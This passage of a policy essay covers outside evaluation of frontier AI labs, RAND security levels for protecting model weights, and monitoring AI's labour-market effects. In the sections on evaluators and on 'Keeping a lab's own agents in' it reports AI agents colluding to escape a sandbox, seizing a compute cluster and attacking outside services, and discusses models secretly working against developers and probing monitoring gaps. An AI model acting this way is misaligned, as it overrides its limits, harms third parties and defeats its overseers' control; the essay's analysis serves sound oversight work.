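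Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, so METR seems to have bargained well. The November report on the pace of Anthropic's research was a separate project that began before this arrangement, so its heavy redactions don't show how the new terms work.

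OpenAI's arrangements are newer and narrower. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will examine alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
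- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish what it finds.

Apollo's terms are the best documented. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. The project had no public start date when OpenAI announced it, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*.

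Critics say this is not the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, doubts that the assessments are independent at all.

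Limits on what employees can tell outside evaluators may matter more than they appear to. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, employees who notice a problem now have more reason to keep quiet, and even evaluators with access to every system need someone to tell them which one to inspect.

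Good access may not be enough if there are too few evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with what the company produces. He still prefers six to none, and thinks the number should grow as the models become more capable. The investigation at OpenAI supports his worry, since its three investigators had to rely on AI to read the evidence.

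### What the laws require

In 2025, Clark listed mandatory testing before release among the measures people would probably regret if powerful AI came late. Lawmakers have since adopted some requirements for outside evaluation, but they are milder than the one he had in mind.

The European Union addresses outside evaluation in a Code of Practice that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies that sign the code must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches early and can't find anyone qualified. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it meets the Act's requirements.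 Those requirements have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to check whether their safeguards work. They must also hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with these duties. An auditor could apparently give a company a clean report without testing a model.

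Two California bills from 2025 focused more on who does the evaluating. As introduced, SB 813 proposed that the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state from 2027 and that people have a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill would require developers to have their models tested.

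None of these measures requires an evaluator's approval before a company releases a model, so they avoid most of the friction that worried Clark. They may also miss some of the danger. Testing before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the models involved were running inside OpenAI. METR had argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before they are released. If so, a law that requires access to a company's internal systems would be more useful than one that adds another test just before release. It might also cause less delay, since evaluators can study a model while the company is still training it.

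### Requiring tests that don't exist

The companies now want more than these laws require. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release and large developers to pay for an annual independent audit. The framework would also override state laws on the same risks. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Khan (2026) examines the proposal clause by clause and asks what would make it work.

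Khan argues that there is no agreed way to measure whether AI is improving itself or whether humans could lose control of it, and that methods for measuring the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons are also unsettled. The proposal never defines "severe risk", though several of its provisions depend on the term. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the definition of an incident that companies had to report was still unsettled. Khan worries that Congress would override the state laws at once and then spend years building their replacement.

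*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, acknowledges that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. It still recommends third-party evaluation and legal protection for the evaluators, because the public knows so little about how the companies work.

The 2026 exercises showed that an evaluator can find weaknesses in a monitoring system without an agreed standard. A standard becomes necessary when the evaluator has to declare a model safe enough, or when a company could lose permission to sell it. A law could therefore require access and published findings now, and wait to set pass marks until the science improves.

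It would still matter who develops the science. OpenAI wants CAISI to work out the methods with the developers, who have much of the expertise. Khan accepts that they have to contribute, but she points out that whoever defines the measure of self-improving AI largely decides what counts as dangerous. She wants the government to publish the methods, ask outsiders to validate them and keep the final say.

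### Evaluators who depend on the companies

FrontierMath, a mathematics test, shows how money can damage trust in an evaluator even if nobody cheats. OpenAI funded the test, but a contract barred its creator, Epoch AI, from revealing this until around the time OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. Epoch then apologised for not being more open. OpenAI could see most of the problems and answers, but Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch had kept some problems back to check results independently.

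When Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, compared with the roughly 25% that OpenAI had announced. The two tests used different sets of problems, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power, so the gap doesn't prove cheating. But Epoch's test shows that an evaluator can take a company's money and still publish a result the company won't like. Epoch could do this only because it had kept control of the test and anyone could use the released model, advantages that an embedded evaluator usually lacks.

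Anthropic will pay directly for an assessment by Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture already have a joint business group, and each expects to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture seems unable to meet that standard. METR has fewer commercial reasons to please Anthropic, but it needs Anthropic to keep giving it access.

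The usual remedies are to rotate auditors and have someone other than the company choose them. Khan suggests a simpler remedy, which is to have a government team assess the labs. Governments tend to certify private assessors when there are too many assessments for officials to carry out themselves, but the United States has only about five frontier labs. A government team could assess all of them, perhaps sooner than anyone could build a private assessment industry, and it would have easier access to classified information about weapons.

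A government team would have its own problems. It would have to recruit from the labs, because few other people have the skills, and some of its staff would expect to go back. It would also be open to political pressure, as CAISI's recent troubles suggest. I would therefore favour combining the two arrangements. Officials could have a legal right of access while nonprofits such as METR continued to publish separately, so that either could embarrass the other.

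### False comfort

An accurate audit can still mislead people about what it didn't cover. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, but the monitoring did not run on the tests during which its agents attacked Hugging Face. An auditor who had confirmed the figure would have been right, but readers would have drawn the wrong conclusion. METR's assessment at Anthropic in March had a similar limit. It covered part of the company's monitoring but not its cybersecurity tests. Later that year, Anthropic disclosed that models in those tests had broken into the systems of three other organisations.

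Charnock and colleagues think the danger is greatest when the public learns only that a review took place, because people may take that as a sign that everything is fine. Detailed reports reduce the danger because they can list what the evaluators did not examine, but they won't eliminate it, because politicians and investors are more likely to remember that METR has an office at Anthropic than to read a section on limitations. Without an imperfect audit, though, the public usually has only the company's own claims, which can be just as falsely reassuring, and the company has a stronger motive to reassure.

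### Who bears the cost, and who can say no

Large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. OpenAI says its framework would protect start-ups by covering only the most capable models. Khan replies that the requirements would still impose a cost on any start-up about to join the leaders, and that OpenAI doesn't say where the threshold would be or who would pay. OpenAI could easily afford the $400,000 spent on analysing the Hugging Face attack, but a small competitor would struggle to. A government could remove much of this objection by paying for the assessments, which it could probably afford with so few companies to assess.

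Voluntary evaluation is also unfair to the companies that agree to it. A company that invites evaluators risks bad publicity, and a court might later order it to hand over what they wrote. After a data breach at the American bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its own security consultant. A lab that admits nobody avoids these risks. One of the better arguments for a mandate is that careful companies would no longer be the only ones taking them.

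The largest companies have also become less likely to lead the backlash that Clark feared. OpenAI and Anthropic both now say they want mandatory tests, but they disagree about what should happen when a model does badly. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or reverse a release, while OpenAI's would only let CAISI recommend changes and require the developer to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline under OpenAI's proposal, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

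Khan thinks OpenAI's version would work for most risks, since bad publicity and the threat of lawsuits give companies good reasons to fix problems. It would be weakest against catastrophes, because a lawsuit can't undo one. The deadline makes this worse, as the rule would have the least effect when CAISI was busiest. She also recognises the case against giving one government office the power to stop a release, and that case is stronger while the tests are immature. Among other things, she suggests a limited extension when CAISI runs late, instead of automatic permission. That would give the testers time to finish without letting them delay a model indefinitely, though CAISI would need enough staff to use the time.

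## Security at frontier labs

A government can test a model and block its release, but that doesn't stop someone who has stolen a copy from using it. Most people who expect powerful AI therefore want the labs to be more secure, though they disagree about how much more. Clark's two lists don't define the point at which worthwhile investment in security becomes regrettable excess.

### What there is to steal

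Most of the discussion is about model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses on them because they combine everything that makes a frontier model expensive. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief who had the weights would need only enough chips to run the model and some knowledge of its design, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights. The thief could then use the model without restrictions or monitoring. Nobody can undo a leak, as Meta found when one of its language models appeared online in 2023.

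Model weights are easier to guard than ideas. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that they take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or read them out over the phone. Few employees need to copy them, because most can work through software that lets them use the model without seeing the weights.

Research secrets are much harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, examines how labs could protect the techniques that make AI better or cheaper. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, a rival that stole a year's worth of techniques could match a lab with roughly a third of the computing power it would otherwise need. These techniques exist in code, documents,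 messages and people's heads. Experts at a RAND workshop said that even an idea as important as the mechanism behind the transformer, the design used in most language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they are a copy of only one model. A stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A well-equipped state might therefore prefer the technique, while a criminal group would probably get more from the weights.

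### RAND's five levels

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They identified 38 ways to steal model weights and found that attackers had already used the great majority of them against real targets. Some are ordinary, such as guessing a password or exploiting outdated software. Others involve bribing employees, getting a spy hired, tampering with equipment before delivery, or picking up the faint signals computers give off. A few are specific to AI, such as writing a prompt that makes the model's computer run the attacker's code. The most extreme are armed break-ins and military takeover.

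The length of the list matters because strong security in one area doesn't make up for weak security in another. A lab with excellent software security can still have its weights stolen if someone has left a spare copy on a less protected machine.

The researchers then asked experts how feasible each method would be for five classes of attacker. Each of RAND's security levels includes everything at the levels below it and adds roughly what a lab would need to withstand one of these classes.

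| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; access controls; basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Tight limits on access to weights; software that makes copying them difficult; two independent layers of security |
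| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can each carry out more than 100 a year | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; integrity tests for some employees; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; hardware and software only from the lab itself or extremely reliable suppliers; eight independent layers |

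The limit on how fast data can leave is one of the cleverer measures, because it works even against an intruder who has beaten every other defense. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the storage system can send out only 10 kilobytes a second, or roughly 1,700 words of text. Copying the weights would take about three years. But a public chatbot might have to send out a thousand times as much text, which would cut the copying time to a little over a day. This may partly explain why some of RAND's experts thought the measure incredibly useful and nearly free, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

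Experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more at each level above. At the extremes, some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted fewer than a few dozen, while others considered that limit unnecessary or impractical.

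RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Standard products and methods could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, so someone would first have to develop new equipment, such as tamper-resistant devices that store weights and let users run the model but not copy it. RAND also thought a lab would probably need help from national security agencies. SL5 calls for protection equivalent to what governments give their most secret intelligence, and a private company can't vet its staff as thoroughly as a government can. A company also may not know what attacks to expect, since many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

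### Where labs stand in 2026

It is hard to say which level any lab has reached, because RAND didn't intend its levels as a formal standard that a company could pass or fail, and labs have good reasons not to publish details of their defences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already follow the basic practices at the lower levels. Anthropic has repaired more than 18,000 internal security problems, which is reassuring about its recent effort but also suggests that its security had many weaknesses beforehand.

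Probably no lab has reached SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published in March 2026, is the first detailed attempt to turn that level into a standard, and it is still a preliminary draft. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose technical group includes engineers from frontier labs and government security specialists. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

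The attacker they have in mind is formidable: the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything publicly known, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's existing network of spies and equipment. Their design has three main parts:

- Developers would train models and use them internally on a network with no outside connections. Offices and data centres on this network could be in different cities, linked by two encryption devices in series from different suppliers.
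- The weights would stay in smaller enclaves inside the network, each in a single building. Only approved code could run there, and physical limits would restrict how much data could leave. Larger transfers would travel on encrypted disks.
- The buildings would follow rules that the US government uses for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence, including shielding against stray radio signals.

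Some of this may not be practical. Developers increasingly want to train one model across several sites, which means moving huge amounts of data between them, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that their limits could rule this out. They also don't know how to reliably detect training data that an enemy has tampered with. The best AI chips still lack some of the protections that SL5 needs. Confidential computing, in which hardware protects data even while a computer is using it, was one of the few measures that RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported. But on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, parts of this protection depend on a separate processor, and commercial versions are not designed to stop someone who can physically attack the hardware.

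The US government has begun work on less ambitious standards. In July, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, published a draft on the security of AI data centres. The draft analyses threats and gaps and offers basic recommendations, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. NIST's agenda (2026) for a workshop that month also lists a RAND standard for SL3 and a CAISI framework for data centres. Existing standards can't be carried over unchanged. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that monitoring tools designed for office networks may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI data centre, and that shutting down part of a data centre to contain an attack wastes valuable computing time.

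*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) is the broadest recent attempt to set priorities. More than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society were consulted, and they rated proposals for importance. The researchers then ranked the proposals again by cost-effectiveness, combining the importance ratings with estimates of how difficult each proposal would be and how much others were already doing on it.

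| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage | A public library of security tools and guidance |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for realistic attack exercises |
| 3 | Rules for what AI agents may access | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management for AI agents |
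| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Studying how an AI system might attack the computers it runs on |

Only two proposals, sharing information and managing the risks of AI agents, are in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. A tamper-proof device for storing weights ranks eighth for importance but does not make the cost-effectiveness list, while government-backed background checks rank tenth for cost-effectiveness. The cheap proposals are worth adopting on any timeline, but a library of guidance is unlikely to stop a foreign intelligence service. Gekker and colleagues disclose that three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to frontier labs and could profit if others followed several of the recommendations, including the one on attack exercises. RAND sent the work to independent reviewers for this reason. Only 14 people attended the workshop that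 scored the proposals for these rankings.

### How much a thief would gain

A lab needs SL4 or SL5 only if a capable state is likely to try to steal from it. The evidence for this is fairly strong. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2024 American intelligence assessment that called AI a priority target for foreign intelligence services, and the experts they consulted consistently said that states were actively targeting American AI. War on the Rocks (2025) refers to a plot to steal AI technology from Google and argues that arresting spies after they have got in is no substitute for keeping them out. Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, went further and told The Washington Times (2024) that others were stealing American AI work "on a routine basis". His claim doesn't distinguish theft of weights from theft of code or ideas, and a state that had stolen a frontier model would be unlikely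 to announce it.

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, which it can collect through the same service customers use. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who attributes part of the rapid progress of Chinese models to distillation of American ones. An isolated network wouldn't prevent distillation of any model the public can use, but it would help protect unreleased models, which outsiders can't query.

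Someone who stole a model's weights would get its dangerous abilities without its safeguards. A lab can refuse requests for help with a biological weapon, watch for suspicious use and close accounts, but none of this works on a copy that someone else is running, and the thief could train that copy to stop refusing. This is a good reason to keep weights from criminals and terrorists. It is a weaker reason to keep them from a major state, which may soon be able to build a similar model. If developers publish open models with the same abilities a few months later, secure labs will only have delayed the danger. The delay is still useful if defenders use it to fix the flaws that such a model could exploit.

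The most ambitious argument for security is that it protects the time a lead gives a lab for safety work. A lab that is a year ahead could in principle spend several months making its models safer and still be in front, but not if a rival has stolen its latest model. Whether this argument is right depends on what rivals steal and how often.

Suppose the best open models are about four months behind the best models on sale, which are three months behind labs' unreleased models. A rival with nothing better than the open models is then about seven months behind the labs' best work. Suppose the rival then steals something but doesn't use it to speed up its own research.

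| What the rival steals | Months behind on the day of the theft | Months behind six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 7 |
| One model that is already on sale | 3 | 7 |
| One unreleased model | 0 | 6 |
| Continuous access, including unreleased models | 0 | 0 |

A single theft of a model already on sale gives a rival a gain of about four months, which disappears as open models catch up. Stealing an unreleased model would gain the rival about seven months. Continuous access gives the rival lasting parity and models that the public has never seen. So the claim that a lead gives a lab no extra time if it can be stolen holds for continuous access but is exaggerated for a single theft.

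Even so, one theft at the wrong moment could do a lot of damage. If a lab stopped for four months of safety work the day after a rival stole its best model, the rival would start level and could move ahead immediately, provided it had the researchers and chips. A theft would also do far more harm if policy lengthened the American lead over China as much as the Institute for Progress hopes, so anyone who wants the government to extend the lead should also want it to pay for better security at the labs.

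The example also suggests that finding intruders quickly could provide much of the benefit of keeping them out. RAND warns that most well-resourced attackers stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them. A lab that found them within weeks would still lose some models, but not its whole lead. This is a more modest aim than SL5, and SL3 already includes several of the tools for it, such as frequent searches for signs of intrusion and fake files that trigger an alarm when opened.

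None of this shows that a lab would use the time it gained to improve safety, since good security protects a reckless company's lead just as well as a careful one's.

### Slower research and unhappy staff

Clark objected that extreme security would make researchers miserable and slow them down, and that labs might abandon it before they needed it. The more detailed plans suggest he was right to worry. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe higher levels of protection for research secrets that involve isolated offices, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. The basic method is compartmentalisation, where each person knows only what their work requires. They expect protecting secrets to hurt productivity more than protecting weights does, because a lab can lock up a file without restricting everyone's conversations. A safety researcher could miss a problem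 because the relevant experiment was in another team's compartment.

The SL5 Task Force wants labs to start work now on whatever takes years, such as secure buildings and better chips, so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Labs could put off most of the daily burden of working under SL5 until they switch.

Paying for SL5 in two stages makes the decision less dependent on a forecast. Suppose SL5 costs 30 and is worth 100 if powerful AI comes soon and nothing if it comes late. A lab should pay the full cost now only if it thinks the chance of early arrival is above 30%. If half of the cost is preparation and the lab pays the rest only when powerful AI is close, preparation is worthwhile at any probability above about 18%. The numbers are invented, but the threshold falls whenever a lab can delay part of the payment until powerful AI is close.

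The plan works only if the lab notices in time. Six months is a long wait if AI is already speeding up its own development, and managers in a close race will be tempted to put off the decision. The target of 2028 or 2029 is also late for the shortest timelines. Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 mainly for a lab where AI can do nearly all of the research, and they note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. A lab could reach that point before its secure buildings were ready if the AI Futures forecasts are right.

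Some of the burden is avoidable. RAND thinks that well-designed software could let many people do research with the weights without being able to copy them. Isolation is hardest for a company that serves the same model to millions of customers. A lab close to automating its research may find it easier than labs do today, because the models it uses internally would matter more to it than those it sells.

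### Secrecy and the pace of the race

Marsh accepts that data centres at SL5 would massively reduce theft, but he is unsure about them as a policy because they would also hide what the labs were doing. He says "bad security is kind of like transparency". A lab that nobody can spy on could let AI improve itself rapidly before any outsider knew.

This is a real drawback, but poor security is a bad way to keep the public informed, because a successful spy reports to a foreign government, and perhaps a competitor, not to Congress or the people who live near the data centre. Embedded evaluators would be a better source. However, the SL5 draft would let only people in its highest vetting tier enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and they would have to work in pairs. A lab that builds such a facility should therefore arrange for evaluators to pass the vetting before the restrictions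 take effect. If it waits until a dispute arises, it can use the vetting process to keep them out.

Marsh also thinks that security could make the race worse. A company that expects rivals to steal its next model has less reason to spend billions on it, so protecting the model gives the company more reason to go fast. The logic is sound, but the effect seems weak. The labs have been racing for years without SL5, and fear of theft doesn't appear to have held them back much, probably because they can earn a great deal from a model before a rival copies it. Security could also slow the race, since a lab that wants to slow down can do so more safely if its models are secure. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on whether the lab's leaders already wanted to slow down.

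### Vetting, and who controls the lab

RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a major risk, and insiders are the hardest to guard against without treating colleagues as suspects. The SL5 draft sorts employees into five tiers by what they can access. The lowest tier would get basic checks and an ordinary confidentiality agreement. People in the top two tiers would be interviewed, as would those who vouch for them. Monitoring would intensify with access, and some restrictions would continue after people left the company. RAND's SL4 adds occasional tests of whether employees can be tempted to break the rules.

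The tiers are a sensible compromise, because most employees would face little more scrutiny than employees of many large companies do. But monitoring for spies can also expose whistleblowers, and employees already have reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators. A lab could reduce this problem by guaranteeing employees a confidential channel to evaluators and regulators, which its security staff can't monitor. Vetting could also shut out good researchers because of where they were born or where their parents live. That would be unfair, and some of them might go to work for a rival.

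Even this would probably not be enough, according to the draft, and labs may need classified contracts, information from intelligence agencies or new laws to vet people properly. Gekker and colleagues also recommend government-backed background checks. An official who decides who may work on frontier models could use that power to punish a lab that criticised the administration. Agencies that helped to secure a lab would also know its defences better than anyone else, so the lab could hardly expect to be secure against them. RAND observes that security will be much harder for labs in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic companies.

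Governments can help labs with security without controlling them. Sharing warnings about foreign hackers or publishing a standard gives officials little power over a lab. The Institute for Progress wants defence and intelligence agencies, CAISI and government-funded research centres to agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility, so that early mistakes happen at the state's expense. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a larger national effort to reach that level. The risk of government control grows when agencies begin to approve staff or run systems inside the company. A law could give anyone who fails the vetting a right of appeal, which would also answer part of the complaint about securitisation by keeping some decisions within ordinary law.

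### Using spies to catch spies

The Institute for Progress's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, also proposes that intelligence agencies take a more active part. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the CIA would work together to track espionage against American AI companies and help the companies resist it. Methods would include monitoring software more closely, compartmentalizing information and physical surveillance. The agencies and companies would also run operations to follow spies and feed them false information. These spies could include AI agents that steal another lab's model or research to improve themselves or complete a task.

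The same agencies would spy more on China's AI industry. They would set up a joint organisation, with staff in one place, to watch Chinese regulators, lab executives, researchers and chip companies. Analysts who follow Chinese technology would have access to all the raw intelligence. The aim is to warn American leaders when Chinese AI is becoming dangerous, when someone is evading export controls or when a lab is ignoring its safety commitments. The president would order all this in a classified memorandum.

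Much of the defensive part would be useful on any timeline. Companies can't investigate a foreign intelligence service themselves, and a spy inside a lab is a problem whether AGI is two years away or 20. Misleading spies may also take fewer resources than keeping every one of them out. A rival that has to check whether a stolen training method is genuine loses time and computing power, even if it gets some real secrets.

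The proposal fits less well with another of the Institute's aims. Fist and colleagues say that any measure should avoid creating an apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, yet outsiders would have difficulty checking a secret order that brought three intelligence agencies into the labs. Congress's intelligence committees could oversee it, and a public version of the memorandum could at least set out what the agencies may not do to employees. The Institute also wants the United States and China to be able to verify each other's promises about AI, but China would have more reason to doubt American data if it knew that American agencies were planting false research.

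### Keeping a lab's own agents in

Security threats can come from a lab's own models as well as from people who want to take something out of the lab. In July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them. They took over a cluster of OpenAI's computers and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less serious incidents.

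An intruder has to break into the lab, while an AI agent already has the access it needs to do its job. A lab can interview a job applicant, and the threat of prison may deter a spy, but neither works on a model. If one copy of a model has a dangerous tendency, thousands of others may share it. Agents can also do serious harm without taking the weights out of the lab, for example by sabotaging its research or, as in July, using its computers to attack someone else.

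Some defences work against both spies and agents. The July agents could not have reached Hugging Face from a network with no outside connections, and a limit on outgoing data would slow a model copying itself out as much as a thief stealing it. But an isolated network would not by itself have stopped the agents from taking over OpenAI's own cluster. To prevent that, a lab needs to give each agent narrow permissions, monitor agents closely and be able to shut them down quickly. It also has to assume that the agents may look for gaps in all three measures.

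Thiergart and colleagues recognise that a misaligned model is a distinct kind of insider threat. The first version of their standard includes no measures specifically for it, although they expect later versions to. They would run AI-led experiments in confined areas away from the weights, which should help. However, the labs that most need SL5 will be those where AI does much of the research, and the rules that keep spies out will also limit how many people can be present. Even a lab that is very hard to steal from could therefore be slow to notice what its own agents are doing.

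## Economic monitoring

Monitoring AI's effects on jobs costs far less than securing a lab and doesn't require anyone to work in a shielded facility. Clark included economic monitoring on his no-regret list so that governments could see the changes AI was causing. Other policies also depend on it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments adjust unemployment insurance and retraining to the effects they observe, which works only if someone can detect those effects soon after they begin and tell, at least roughly, whether AI caused them.

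### Who measures what

Statistical agencies ask firms whether they use AI and ask households who has a job. Payroll companies know whom their clients employ each month, and AI companies know what people ask their models to do. The table compares the main American sources. Its payroll row describes the sample from the payroll company ADP that *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analyses.

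| Source | Frequency | Delay | Coverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Every two weeks | Weeks | Firms with employees | A firm with one AI user can count the same as a firm full of them |
| Current Population Survey | Monthly | Weeks | About 60,000 households | Too few young people in any one occupation |
| ADP payroll records | Monthly | About six weeks | 3.5 to 5 million full-time staff, at firms that stayed in the data throughout | Too many large firms and AI-exposed jobs, and hardly any very small firms |
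| Anthropic Economic Index | Every few months | Anthropic decides | Users of Anthropic's Claude | One company's customers, and their conversations instead of their jobs |

None of these sources shows whether firms that adopt AI then hire fewer people, which is what a government would most like to know. The Census Bureau's survey covers AI use but not the ages and occupations of a firm's staff. ADP's records include those but don't show whether the employer uses AI.

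Researchers get around this by giving each occupation an exposure score. They produced the best-known scores by using GPT-4 to rate how far a language model could automate each task in an occupation. A high score means that AI could do much of the work, whether or not any employer has tried it.

### When the question changes

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the official record of how quickly American firms are adopting AI. In September 2023, when the survey first included a question about AI use, 3.7% of firms reported using AI, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) mentions in a note that the Bureau changed the question in November 2025. A trend line from 2023 to 2026 therefore combines answers to two different questions.

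In a hypothetical group of 100 firms, 10 use AI to make what they sell, and another eight use it only for office work such as drafting job adverts. A question about making products would give an adoption rate of 10%, while a question about any business purpose would give 18%. If the agency switched from the narrow question to the broad one, measured adoption would rise by eight percentage points even though no firm had changed its use of AI. The agency could put each question to half the firms for a few months and calculate a conversion factor, but the factor would go out of date if office use then spread faster than other uses.

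Survey estimates of AI use also depend on who answers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of American workers use AI. A manager may truthfully answer that the firm doesn't use AI even when half the staff use chatbots.

Company data have the same problem. The March 2025 release of Anthropic's index covered only people using its consumer app. Later releases added businesses that connect Claude to their own software, so a change between releases could come from the new customers rather than a change in how people work.

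### The payroll study

Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and followed employment in each from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. If employment in November 2022 is set to 100, these changes bring it to about 89 and 110, and the difference between them is the 19% gap that made headlines in August 2026.

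The 19% figure doesn't mean that 19% of young workers in these jobs were dismissed or that 19% of the jobs disappeared. The total number of 22-to-25-year-olds working at these firms fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss. Employment across all ages rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Experienced workers in exposed jobs showed no comparable gap. Firms were hiring fewer young workers, but young workers weren't leaving or losing their jobs more often than before.

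The gap widened by four points in a year, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in the latest version of the study. The first version, in August 2025, reported a 13% decline after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms. The latest version leads with a simpler measure that needs no such adjustment, so comparing its 19% with the earlier 13% would overstate the growth.

The best evidence that AI caused the fall in young workers' employment relies on Anthropic's index, which labels conversations by whether people use Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it. Their employment fell in occupations where people mostly have Claude do the task, but not in the same way where people mostly use it for help. Higher interest rates wouldn't obviously explain that difference. However, Claude does the labelling, and its users may not be typical.

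Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested other explanations. The table shows, in percentage points, how far employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth after allowing for each explanation. Standard errors, which measure the uncertainty from chance, are in brackets. A result smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

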